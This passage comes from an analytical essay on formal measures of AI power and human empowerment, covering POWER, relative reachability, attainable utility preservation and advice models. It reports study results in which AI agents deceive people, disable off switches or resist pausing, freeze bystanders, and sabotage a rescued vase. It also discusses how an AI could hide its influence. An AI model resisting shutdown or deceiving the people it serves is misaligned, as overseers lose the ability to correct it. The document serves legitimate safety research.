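Turner and colleagues address this sensitivity by taking any distribution over goals and comparing states across every version of it that reassigns the rewards among the outcomes. A state that offers more options has more POWER than one with fewer in at least half of the versions where the two differ. In the eight-outcome example, swapping the rewards of 1 with 7 and of 2 with 8 turns any version in which the humans have more POWER into one in which the AI does, because the AI can then get every reward the humans could get before. If the goal is to reach one particular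 outcome, there are eight versions. The AI has more POWER in four of them, the humans have more in two, and they tie in two.

The vote counts every version equally, and the paper acknowledges that some versions may be much more likely than others. AI developers try to specify good goals, so the goals of real systems won't be a random sample. According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that theorems of this kind don't show what they are claimed to show and don't strongly support worries about an AI catastrophe. Going from "most rearrangements of the rewards" to "most goals an AI system might really have" requires evidence about how training produces goals, which the mathematics can't provide.

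### Can any ranking avoid the choice?

Tarsney defends part of the claim that power is useful for most goals, but also proves a limit on how far anyone can measure power without knowing something about goals. He describes an agent's power by the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The safest comparison is dominance, where one agent can bring about everything another can. Dominance holds whatever the agents want, but he notes that it will rarely if ever rank real options, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

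He then relaxes it by ignoring which outcomes are which. One position gives at least as much power as another if relabelling the outcomes would make it dominate. This ranks the AI above the humans in the eight-outcome example, because relabelling 7 and 8 as 1 and 2 puts the humans' list inside the AI's. For any distribution that treats all the outcomes alike, the AI's POWER is then at least as high as the humans', but the ranking doesn't determine how much higher. If no reward is negative, the AI's POWER can be anywhere from one to two times the humans', as the second and third rows of the table show.

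Treating all outcomes alike still doesn't settle every comparison. Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two positions. With eight outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out one outcome and then gives it one of the other seven at random. The second lets the agent favour one outcome, which then has a probability of 3/10, while each of the others has 1/10.

An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it can always avoid the bad outcome. In the second position, it would avoid it only 90% of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where it gets that outcome 30% of the time rather than about 14%. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is slightly higher in the second position, at 0.58 compared with 0.56.

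Tarsney therefore concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles alone must either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. One can still define a measure that ranks every pair, and Tarsney mentions one. It finds the highest probability with which the agent could land in each possible set of outcomes, then averages those probabilities. This gives the AI 15/16 and the humans 3/4. The measure is the same as POWER when a fair coin decides whether each outcome is worth 0 or 1, so it still relies on an assumption about goals, although its definition doesn't mention them.

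The choice of distribution over goals matters less when an agent's power is close to absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have at least as much POWER as any other agent under every distribution, and Tarsney shows that almost-absolute power is almost as attractive. The measures should therefore largely agree about a single AI system that gained close to complete control. If many AI systems and people each hold some power and none comes close to absolute control, as Tarsney describes the present human world, comparisons of their power are much more likely to depend on the goals.

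### Power that an agent doesn't know how to use

V* assumes that the agent acts perfectly, which can overstate the agent's power. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where you could buy the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They suggest replacing the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows about.

In one example, an agent could in principle reach five final states, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. The agent's POWER grows as it learns to reach more of these states, even though its options stay the same. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is 1/2 when it knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it also finds the last two.

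This version seems better suited to comparing humans with AI systems. A regulator might have the legal authority to order any change to an AI model, but it can't use most of that authority if it doesn't know which changes would have the effect it wants. However, using this version requires knowing how each agent would act on each possible goal, which is much harder to find out than what its options are.

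*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended the results about power-seeking from perfect decision-makers to many other decision procedures. Turner has since warned against using theorems about optimal behaviour to forecast what trained systems will do. That criticism applies more to the prediction that AI systems will seek POWER than to POWER as a measure. The original paper already shows that the action leading to more POWER isn't always the best choice for most goals. In one case, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is the best choice for two thirds of goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

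### Several agents at once

Both measures describe one agent and treat other agents as part of its environment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual definition of empowerment doesn't extend directly to several agents that interact. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a person's empowerment relative to the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions. In their example with the switches, the person's abilities never change, and the robot's policy alone determines whether their empowerment is 9 bits or 3.70 bits.

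Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER in a similar way. They hold the other players' strategies fixed, find the best result the remaining player could get in response, and average that result over the player's possible goals.

Suppose the AI holds the controls in the eight-outcome example, but the humans have a switch that cancels its choice and returns the world to the random draw. The rewards are again independent and between 0 and 1.

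| What the humans do | The AI's POWER |
|---|---|
| They never use the switch | 0.80 |
| They toss a coin to decide | 0.65 |
| They use it unless the AI picks outcome 1 or 2 | A little over 0.67 |
| They always use it | 0.50 |

The AI has the same controls in every row. To calculate its POWER, we have to predict what the humans would do, and they might behave differently once they saw what the AI was doing. We could instead follow Oberman and measure what the AI can guarantee whatever the humans do. Here that is 0.50, the same as for an agent with no controls. But this would understate the AI's influence if the humans were never going to use the switch.

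When agents' options depend on one another, their power needn't add up to a fixed total. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Given how the others would respond, each friend has absolute power over the topping.

The same thing can happen between opponents. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match and the other wins a point if they differ, so each round has exactly one point to win. Suppose both players always show heads. The player who wants a match could win every round by continuing, and the other could by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If both choose at random with even odds, neither can average more than 1/2 a point per round by changing strategy, so each has a POWER of 1/2, for a total of 1.

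Stavrianos and Turner proved a general version of this for games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. The players' POWER adds up to at least that amount, and equals it only when each player is making the best possible response to the others. An AI system could therefore gain POWER without any new abilities if the people who oppose it became worse at responding. We also can't find the combined power of a group of AI systems by adding up their separate scores.

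It also follows that one agent's gain in POWER need not be another's loss. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Tarsney also leaves this question open, but he expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, since each can then be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it.

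## Human power as the range of goals people can attain

Empowerment and the standard version of POWER leave out whether people know how to use the influence they have. An alternative is to count the goals that people would attain in practice, given what they know, how often they make mistakes and what everyone else is likely to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, calling it ICCEA power, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. They developed it further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They meant it as an objective for AI systems, which would try to keep human power high instead of pursuing some other reward. But it can also measure how much power people have at a given time, which is necessary for comparing humans with AI systems.

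### From empowerment to attainable goals

Other researchers had already tried building AI assistants that maximise a user's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment is hard to compute and that the behaviour used to compute it is unlike human behaviour. Empowerment is a channel capacity, and to reach it an agent has to randomise its actions, whereas a person with a goal picks the actions that lead to it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* adds that empowerment isn't clearly related to attaining goals, doesn't account for people's limited rationality, and provides no way to combine several people's scores.

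Their replacement starts from a list of goals a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. The AI system doesn't try to work out which goal the person actually has, because the authors think that goals change and that behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. For each goal on the list, the system instead makes a prediction:

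1. It supposes that the person is pursuing this goal.
2. It predicts what they would do. In the 2025 version, they act partly from habit and partly by choosing, with some mistakes, whatever looks best to them. They judge this by their own beliefs about other people, and they assume that the AI will do the worst thing it hasn't committed itself not to do.
3. It calculates how likely the goal is to come about, using its own best estimate of what other people and the AI itself will do.

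A person's ignorance affects the result through the second step, and other people's interference affects it through the third. The formula then combines the results for all the goals:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

- V(g) is the probability that the person attains goal *g* if they pursue it.
- Σ means that we add up the terms for every goal on the list.
- ζ (zeta) is an exponent greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably.
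- The logarithm turns the total into bits, so someone who can attain any of *k* goals with certainty scores log₂ *k*.

If ζ were 1, two goals with a 50% chance each would count as much as one that is certain to be attained. With ζ = 2, the authors' preferred value, each uncertain goal counts a quarter as much as a certain one, so the two together count half as much.

In the 2026 version, the second step can use any model of how people behave, and the score also discounts goals that take longer to attain. The formula follows from a list of requirements. One is that a choice between two certain outcomes should give more power than a choice between two coin tosses, so ζ must be above 1. Another is that the scores for two unrelated situations should add up, which leads to the logarithm.

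### The humans' score in the eight-outcome example

Suppose each of the eight outcomes is a possible goal and the humans hold the controls. If the controls always work, the humans can attain either goal 7 or goal 8 with certainty but none of the others, so they score log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. If they succeed only half the time and otherwise get the other outcome, they score log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit.

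| How often the humans get the outcome they choose | Empowerment | Human power, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Half the time | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| Never, because the buttons are swapped and they don't know it | 1 bit | No lower limit |

The last row shows a clear improvement on empowerment, which ignores whether people know about the swap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point with a scrambled interface that delivers the wrong result for every goal. Once people know, human power returns to 1 bit.

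Negative scores are harder to interpret. If one outcome is certain whatever the person does, the score is 0. If chance picks among eight equally likely outcomes, the score is log₂(8 × 1/64) = −3 bits. The person has no influence in either case, so the score partly measures how predictable the world is. One reason for choosing ζ = 2 is that it makes the scale symmetrical. In this example it runs from −3 bits, when the outcome is left entirely to chance, to 3 bits, when the person has full control over it.

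*A Fair Objective* also requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, including the state the person is already in. This requirement keeps individual scores from falling below 0. If we add "stay at the start" to the list of goals and ignore discounting, the humans' scores become log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits with reliable controls and log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits with controls that work half the time. The gap is then 1 bit instead of 2, although the controls haven't changed.

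Choosing the list of goals raises much the same problem as choosing the distribution over goals in POWER. If the AI holds the controls, the same formula gives it a score of 2 bits. Suppose we again split each of outcomes 1 to 6 into ten variants, with chance determining the variant, and list every variant as a separate goal. The AI can then attain any of 40 goals with a probability of 1/10, so its score falls to log₂(40 × 1/100) = −1.32 bits, below the humans' 1 bit, while its empowerment stays at 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that treating single states as goals behaves badly when someone describes the world in more detail. This is one reason why they let a goal be a set of states, though someone still has to choose the sets.

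Empowerment and this kind of power can also rank states differently in environments that nobody designed to make them differ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set ζ to 1 and generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.58, so they ranked a pair of states the same way roughly 79% of the time. The environments had no useless switches or scrambled controls, which made agreement more likely.

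### Combining people and times

To combine individual scores into a present total, P, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

The sum now runs over people, and ξ (xi) determines how much priority the least powerful get. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0. If one of them loses their only choice and falls to 0 bits, the total is negative however much power the other gains. The paper connects this to the idea of minimal individual rights.

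This protection weakens quickly as the group grows. If three people have 1 bit each, an AI can raise the total by taking away one person's only choice, as long as each of the other two ends up with more than 2 bits. Under the 2025 paper's formula, ξ must be at least log₂(*k* + 1) to protect that choice against any gain to *k* other people who start with 1 bit each. That minimum is about 10 for a thousand other people and about 33 for eight billion, but the paper uses 1.

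Inequality aversion also doesn't guarantee an equal split of resources. The AI would share money equally if each extra unit gave a person as many extra bits of power as the unit before it, or fewer. But if power grew with the square of a person's resources, the AI could do best by giving everything to one person.

More strangely, adding a person lowers the total unless that person is infinitely powerful. One person with 1 bit has a total of 1, and adding a second person with 1 bit lowers it to 0, although nobody has lost any power. This makes no difference while the population is fixed, but it would matter a great deal for an AI system that could influence the population size. The paper acknowledges that problems of population ethics are likely to arise.

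The long-term score, L, combines these totals over time:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^t × 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]

- P_t is the total *t* steps from now.
- γ is the AI's discount factor.
- η (eta) penalises unequal power over time. Apart from discounting, a total of 1 bit now and 1 bit later scores higher than 0 bits now and 2 later.
- ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty about how much power people will have.
- E is the average over the possible futures.

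The 2025 version corresponds to ρ = 1, which makes the score much easier to calculate one step at a time. The AI then maximises the score "softly", choosing better actions more often, but not always. The parameter β sets how much more often. When β is 5, an action that leads to one more bit of long-term power is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen. The 2025 version avoids full maximisation because the metric is expected to miss some important aspects of power, which a determined maximiser might sacrifice.

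### What an AI system would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld, a simulated floor plan divided into squares. A locked door separated a simulated person from the square they wanted to reach, and only the robot could use the key. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted, so every open square was a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, ξ to 1, η to 1.1 and β to 5, with discount factors of 0.99. They trained the robot five times from different random starting points, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way so that the person could get through.

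This experiment shows that the robot can learn several useful steps without guessing the person's goal. It doesn't show that the new metric works better than empowerment, since opening the door also increases the number of squares the person can reach. The map had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would share power between people. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves them to a companion paper.

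The other predictions come from small mathematical models. In one, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and the robot doesn't know which. If it just does A, the person scores 0 bits, because one result is certain. If it offers two unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess and scores −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits itself to obeying them, the person can score up to 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to make its behaviour predictable. However, with ζ = 2, labelled buttons score higher than just doing A only if the person would press the right one more than about 71% of the time. If the robot expected the person to do worse than that, it would do A without offering a choice.

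Another model concerns how many options a robot should offer a person. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, but people make more mistakes with longer menus. The best number is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β now measures how reliably the person chooses. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits of power, compared with 1.8 for five options and 1.5 for a hundred. But with 19 options, the person picks the one they want only 53% of the time. Many people would presumably prefer a shorter menu, which a larger ζ would produce.

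The robot also has a reason to ask for confirmation, which a robot that maximised empowerment would not have. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, asking once raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it, because the extra delay outweighs the reduction in errors. The 2025 version counted the delay differently and recommended asking twice.

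### Incentives the authors concede

An AI with this objective might deceive people. Heitzig and Potham imagine two people who can each push ahead or give way:

| What they do | Chance that each attains their goal |
|---|---|
| Both push ahead | 1/6 and 1/6 |
| One pushes ahead and the other gives way | 1 and 1/3 |
| Both give way | 3/4 and 3/4 |

Each person does best by doing the opposite of the other. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one pushes ahead and the other gives way, and their total with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1 is −3.3 bits. If the AI makes each believe the other will push ahead, both give way, and the total rises to −1.8 bits. So the AI would prefer to mislead both of them. The paper proposes adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour but doesn't test it.

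The AI might also refuse to let people turn it off. *A Fair Objective* considers a person who can attain 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. If the person could attain only 50 goals without the AI, the same formulas give a limit of about one in a hundred. This seems to me the paper's most worrying result, because it means that an AI system becomes less willing to be paused as it becomes more useful.

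A third model concerns inequality between people and AI systems. A robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some aspect of the world. In every box, fewer than half the switches have labels that a human can read. The robot gives the person the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that the person can't use would delay the next box. If each box held ten switches and four were readable, then after five boxes the person would have 20 and the robot 30. The person gains power at every step, but less than the robot does. The objective doesn't discourage this, because it includes only human power. Something similar could happen if an AI did scientific research and people could understand only some of the results.

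The AI can also be paternalistic. In a model where a person can attain 100 goals but could take a pill that causes a permanent coma, the AI provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million.

The paper says it isn't clear that deception, resisting a pause or growing inequality should count as undesirable, since the AI does these things only when they increase total human power. But that defence works only if the metric captures everything that matters about power, and the paper recommends soft maximisation because its authors don't think it does. The paper also calls for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

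### Helping one person at another's expense

Heitzig and Potham's total includes everybody the AI affects, whereas most AI assistants work for a particular user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how helping one user affects bystanders. They measured a form of empowerment rather than human power, namely how much a person's actions affect the state of the world three steps later. A bystander counts as disempowered if their empowerment is lower with a trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

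The researchers built simulated 5 × 5 grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

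| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander, but some stayed on the bystander's goal or in a narrow gap. The assistants that inferred the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the ones that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to stop it. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, so the objective mattered as well as the capability.

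The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because doing so wouldn't help the user. A random assistant would sometimes let the bystander out, so the trained one counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander is no worse off than it would be with no assistant.

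Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that adds the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. They tested it on 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. This suggests that including bystanders in the total, as Heitzig and Potham do, would help bystanders but somewhat hinder the user. Yang and colleagues did not test Heitzig and Potham's formula, which gives extra weight to whoever has the least power.

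### What the score leaves out

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves out people's influence over what others can attain. Someone who can lock another person's controls, but gains nothing for their own goals by doing so, scores the same as someone who can't. This "power over" the other person would count only if the list of goals included states of the world in which the other person is locked out. The omission is serious for anyone who wants to know who runs a society, because employers, officials and media owners have much of their influence through other people. The paper suggests also scoring groups by the goals their members could attain together, but doesn't develop the idea.

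The score also doesn't distinguish between power that people have themselves and power that depends on an AI's cooperation. Suppose the AI holds the controls in the eight-outcome example and reliably does whatever the humans ask. The humans can then attain any of outcomes 1 to 4, so they score 2 bits, compared with 1 bit when they hold the controls themselves. By this measure, they gain power by handing the controls to the AI, even though it could stop obeying them at any time. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance, at every step, that it will break down or turn against people, so that it avoids making them too dependent on it. Oberman's measure addresses dependence more directly, because it would count only what the humans could still guarantee if the AI stopped cooperating.

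## Influence as distance from what would have happened anyway

Another way to measure an AI system's influence is to compare the world that contains it with a world that doesn't. People often make this kind of comparison when they ask what would have happened if an inventor had died young. It requires a baseline and a way to measure how much the actual world differs from it.

The most developed versions of this approach come from research on *side effects*, meaning the damage an AI might do while pursuing a task. A robot carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase unless its designers gave it one, and they can't list everything it should avoid breaking. Researchers therefore tried to define "impact" in general, so they could penalise the robot for causing it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baselines in this work are reference points for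 measuring impact, not the AI's performance. That suits a measure of influence, because influence can be large whether its effects are good or bad.

### Which world to compare with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reduce the agent's reward at every step by an amount that depends on its impact:

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

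Here d measures the difference and β sets the weight of the impact penalty. The penalty should be small enough that an agent told to make an omelette will still break eggs, but large enough that it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

They compare three baselines:

- **The starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction from the start** is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
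- **Inaction from now**, which they call stepwise inaction, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. A starting-state baseline counts the customer's meal as a change and penalizes the agent for it. Under either inaction baseline there is no penalty, because the customer would have eaten anyway. Agents trained with the starting-state baseline and either of the two more sensitive measures of difference described below knocked the sushi off the belt, while agents trained with the inaction baselines left it alone.

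In another simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would soon have broken if the agent had never acted, so when the baseline is inaction from the start, an intact vase counts as a difference at every later step. The researchers tested eight versions of the penalty with this baseline. In five of them, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. No version did this when the baseline was inaction from now, because the agent was penalized for the rescue only once.

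| Baseline | The customer has eaten the sushi | The rescued vase is still whole much later |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Different | Different only in where the vase is |
| Inaction from the start | The same | Different, because the vase would have broken |
| Inaction from now | The same | The same, because the vase is now safe anyway |

Putting the vase back is bad behaviour, but the measurement that causes it looks correct. The vase still exists because the agent rescued it, however long ago that was. So inaction from the start is probably the better baseline for measuring influence over the future, even though inaction from now was better for training the agent.

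A baseline of inaction from the start becomes harder to estimate over time, because it requires working out a whole alternative history. Doing nothing also isn't always neutral. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. If the baseline is inaction from now on, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

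The two inaction baselines could give even more different results for an AI that runs an electricity grid. If the AI did nothing from now on, there might be a blackout, so its influence looks enormous. This comparison shows how much people depend on the AI. The other baseline shows how much the AI has changed the world, by comparing today's world with one where it had never done anything. In that world, engineers would probably have run the grid some other way, and things might look much the same.

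### Lost states and changed abilities

We also need to decide what d measures. One simple option is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But then any irreversible change gets the maximum score, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose *relative reachability*, which looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

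d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) is how well the agent can reach state s from state x. If we ignore how long it takes, this is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching s. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a room contains three whole vases and an agent can break any of them, so it can reach eight arrangements of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase permanently rules out four of these arrangements, which gives a score of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. More damage scores higher, but in a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would still score 0.5, more than breaking the other 99 would add. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about some states than others, and suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback.

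Unlike empowerment, this measure changes when one option replaces another. If someone rewired the humans' controls in the eight-outcome example to produce outcomes 5 and 6 instead of 7 and 8, the humans would still have 1 bit of empowerment. Their relative reachability score would be 2/8, or 0.25, because they could no longer reach two of the eight outcomes.

The same formula can give one action different scores, depending on the baseline. Suppose the AI takes the controls and picks outcome 1, and we measure what the humans have lost. If the humans would otherwise have held the controls, they have lost the ability to secure outcome 7 or 8, which again scores 0.25. If nobody would have held them, the humans have lost a 1/8 chance of each of seven outcomes, which scores about 0.11.

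Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the ability to achieve goals instead. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, starts with a set of test goals. The score for an action a is:

Penalty(a) = Σ |Q(a) − Q(∅)|

- Q(a) is the most reward the agent could expect on a test goal if it took action a now and then pursued that goal perfectly.
- Q(∅) is the same thing if the agent did nothing at this step, so the baseline is inaction from now.
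- Σ adds up the differences over all the test goals.

The penalty is then divided by the total of the Q(∅) values, so the units of reward don't matter. Suppose a factory robot has two test goals, delivering parcels and weaving cloth. If it does nothing now, it could earn 10 on the first or 5 on the second. Taking a shortcut that wrecks the loom would change these to 12 and 0. The penalty is 2 + 5 = 7, or about 0.47 after dividing by 15.

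POWER uses the same quantities, but averages over the goals before two situations are compared. The robot's average falls only from 7.5 to 6, because its gain on one goal offsets part of its loss on the other.

The test goals can be random. In small simulated grids, five random goals were enough to make an agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. Turner and colleagues think this works because abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a broken machine sets back every plan that needed it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method.

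Gains in an agent's abilities count as well as losses, because a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If it expects its operators to shut it down when it does nothing, avoiding shutdown would increase its ability to achieve almost every goal. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues that used inaction from the start as the baseline, agents disabled the off switch when the penalty covered only losses in reachability or attainable reward, but not when it also covered gains.

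Counting gains is useful for measuring influence too, since arguments about AI risk often concern systems that gain new abilities. However, attainable utility preservation measures only changes in the agent's own abilities. A robot that locked a door used only by people would score zero if the door made no difference to the robot's own test goals. To measure the effect on people, we would have to apply the formula to them, as above.

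Comparing an action with a single step of inaction can also miss most of its effect. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and the only test goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at once scores only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it at the next. Compared with being shut down, disabling it would score 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. Turner and colleagues solve this by projecting several steps ahead and comparing what happens if the agent acts once and then does nothing with what happens if it does nothing throughout.

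### Differences that nobody could have predicted

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use a world in which the AI is never switched on as the baseline. They imagine that the signal to start the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. We can then compare a forecast of the future given that the signal got through with a forecast given that it didn't. Both forecasts describe ordinary events, so this avoids Altair's question about which matter to remove from the world.

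They point out that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. A commercial AI system would raise a similar problem, because a competitor might soon release something like it. The world without one company's model may contain nearly as much AI as the world with it, so every model can score low against this baseline even if AI as a whole has changed the world a great deal.

The bigger difficulty is that every action eventually changes everything. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. The breakfast made a large difference, but they don't want to count it as a large impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close. They propose to look instead at the changes that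 someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on.

Influence, in Armstrong and Levinstein's sense, is how much the AI's presence changes a good forecast. It is easy to confuse with the counterfactual difference, which is how much the outcome differs from what would have happened otherwise. The breakfast and Lorenz's butterfly can both make an enormous counterfactual difference, but the breakfast changes a good forecast very little.

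Whether the AI influenced the election depends on who makes the forecast. If the AI predicted that serving apricots at breakfast would produce a vote for Alice, and served them for that reason, then it steered the election. An AI that got better at prediction could therefore gain influence without any new ability to act. An outside observer who couldn't make the same prediction would not recognize the breakfast as a way of steering the election.

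Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to measure the difference between the forecasts:

- Describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Then find the combination of values whose probability the AI changes most.
- Take a large set of possible goals and find the one whose expected success depends most on whether the AI is on.
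- Ask how much data about the world, perhaps fifty years later, an ideal reasoner would need before it could tell whether the AI had ever been on. They compare an AI that leaves no trace to a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record survives.

The last of these can measure fame instead of influence. If a museum kept a harmless chess program on display, an ideal reasoner could easily tell that the program had existed. The first has a different weakness because, with a billion facts, every exact combination is extremely unlikely with or without the AI. An AI could change almost everything about the future and still get a tiny score, as long as it didn't make any one combination likely.

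In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong uses these ideas in reverse to find powerful agents. He defines the powerful agent as the part of the world, at a given moment, that would be most valuable to know about for predicting the future, or alternatively the part that would be most valuable to change. Either test would pick out a superintelligent AI, but also an asteroid on course for Earth. As a commenter observed, the definition covers powerful things whether or not they are agents.

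An AI might try to hide by basing its behaviour on the exact positions of all the atoms in the solar system, which would make every atom important. Armstrong replies that the atoms would lose their importance if we took the AI away. He adds that importance would be concentrated in the events leading up to the AI's creation. By this measure, the engineer who switches it on might be extremely powerful just beforehand, even if they have no idea what will follow.

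### An AI that only gives advice

In the model Oberman published in August 2026, the AI can act only through a person who may follow its advice. In each round, the person does what the AI recommends with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. When ε is 0, the advice has no effect, and when ε is 1, the AI effectively chooses the person's actions.

Oberman defines the AI's power as the largest shift it can cause from the person's default course, measured by *total variation*. The total variation between two forecasts is the sum of the increases in probability for every outcome that is more likely in the second than in the first. This is the share of probability that has to move to turn one forecast into the other. It is 0 if the forecasts are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. Suppose someone would normally walk to work 70% of the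 time and take the bus 30% of the time. With an AI's advice, they walk 50% of the time, take the bus 40% and take a taxi 10%. The bus and the taxi each gain 10 percentage points, so the total variation is 0.2.

Oberman compares this definition to the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power as getting someone to act as they otherwise wouldn't, which is close to Bales's "power over". Here, the default course is what the person would otherwise do. In a full calculation, each of the two forecasts gives the share of time the person spends taking each action in each state, with later times counting for less.

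In the eight-outcome example, with the untouched world as the default, the AI can raise the probability of outcome 1 from 1/8 to 1. That is a shift of 7/8, and no other choice on its list produces a larger one. The humans can do the same with outcome 7, so they also score 7/8. The AI's longer list of choices doesn't raise its score, because the measure depends only on the largest shift.

Someone who held the controls but had to pick outcome 3 would also score 7/8 despite having no choice, which is a weakness in a measure of steering. One possible fix is to compare the results an agent can choose between with each other, instead of comparing each with the default. The AI and the humans would then both score 1, since each can choose between two results that don't overlap, and the person who had to pick outcome 3 would score 0.

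The score also depends on the default. If the humans would otherwise have held the controls and picked outcome 7, the AI's score rises from 7/8 to 1, because the AI can replace an outcome that was certain by default with a different one.

Total variation also doesn't measure how much a change matters. An AI that moves 10% of the probability from tea to coffee gets the same score as one that moves 10% from peace to nuclear war. Oberman accepts this. He also accepts that the capacity to do harm counts as much as the capacity to help, which he thinks is right for measuring a threat. He says that giving more weight to bigger changes would require a measure of the distance between states, which his model doesn't have. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) at least keeps track of which events have changed. It gives a positive number to each future event that an action makes more likely and a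 negative number to each one it makes less likely, so anyone can later check the effect on whatever they care about.

### What the person can still guarantee

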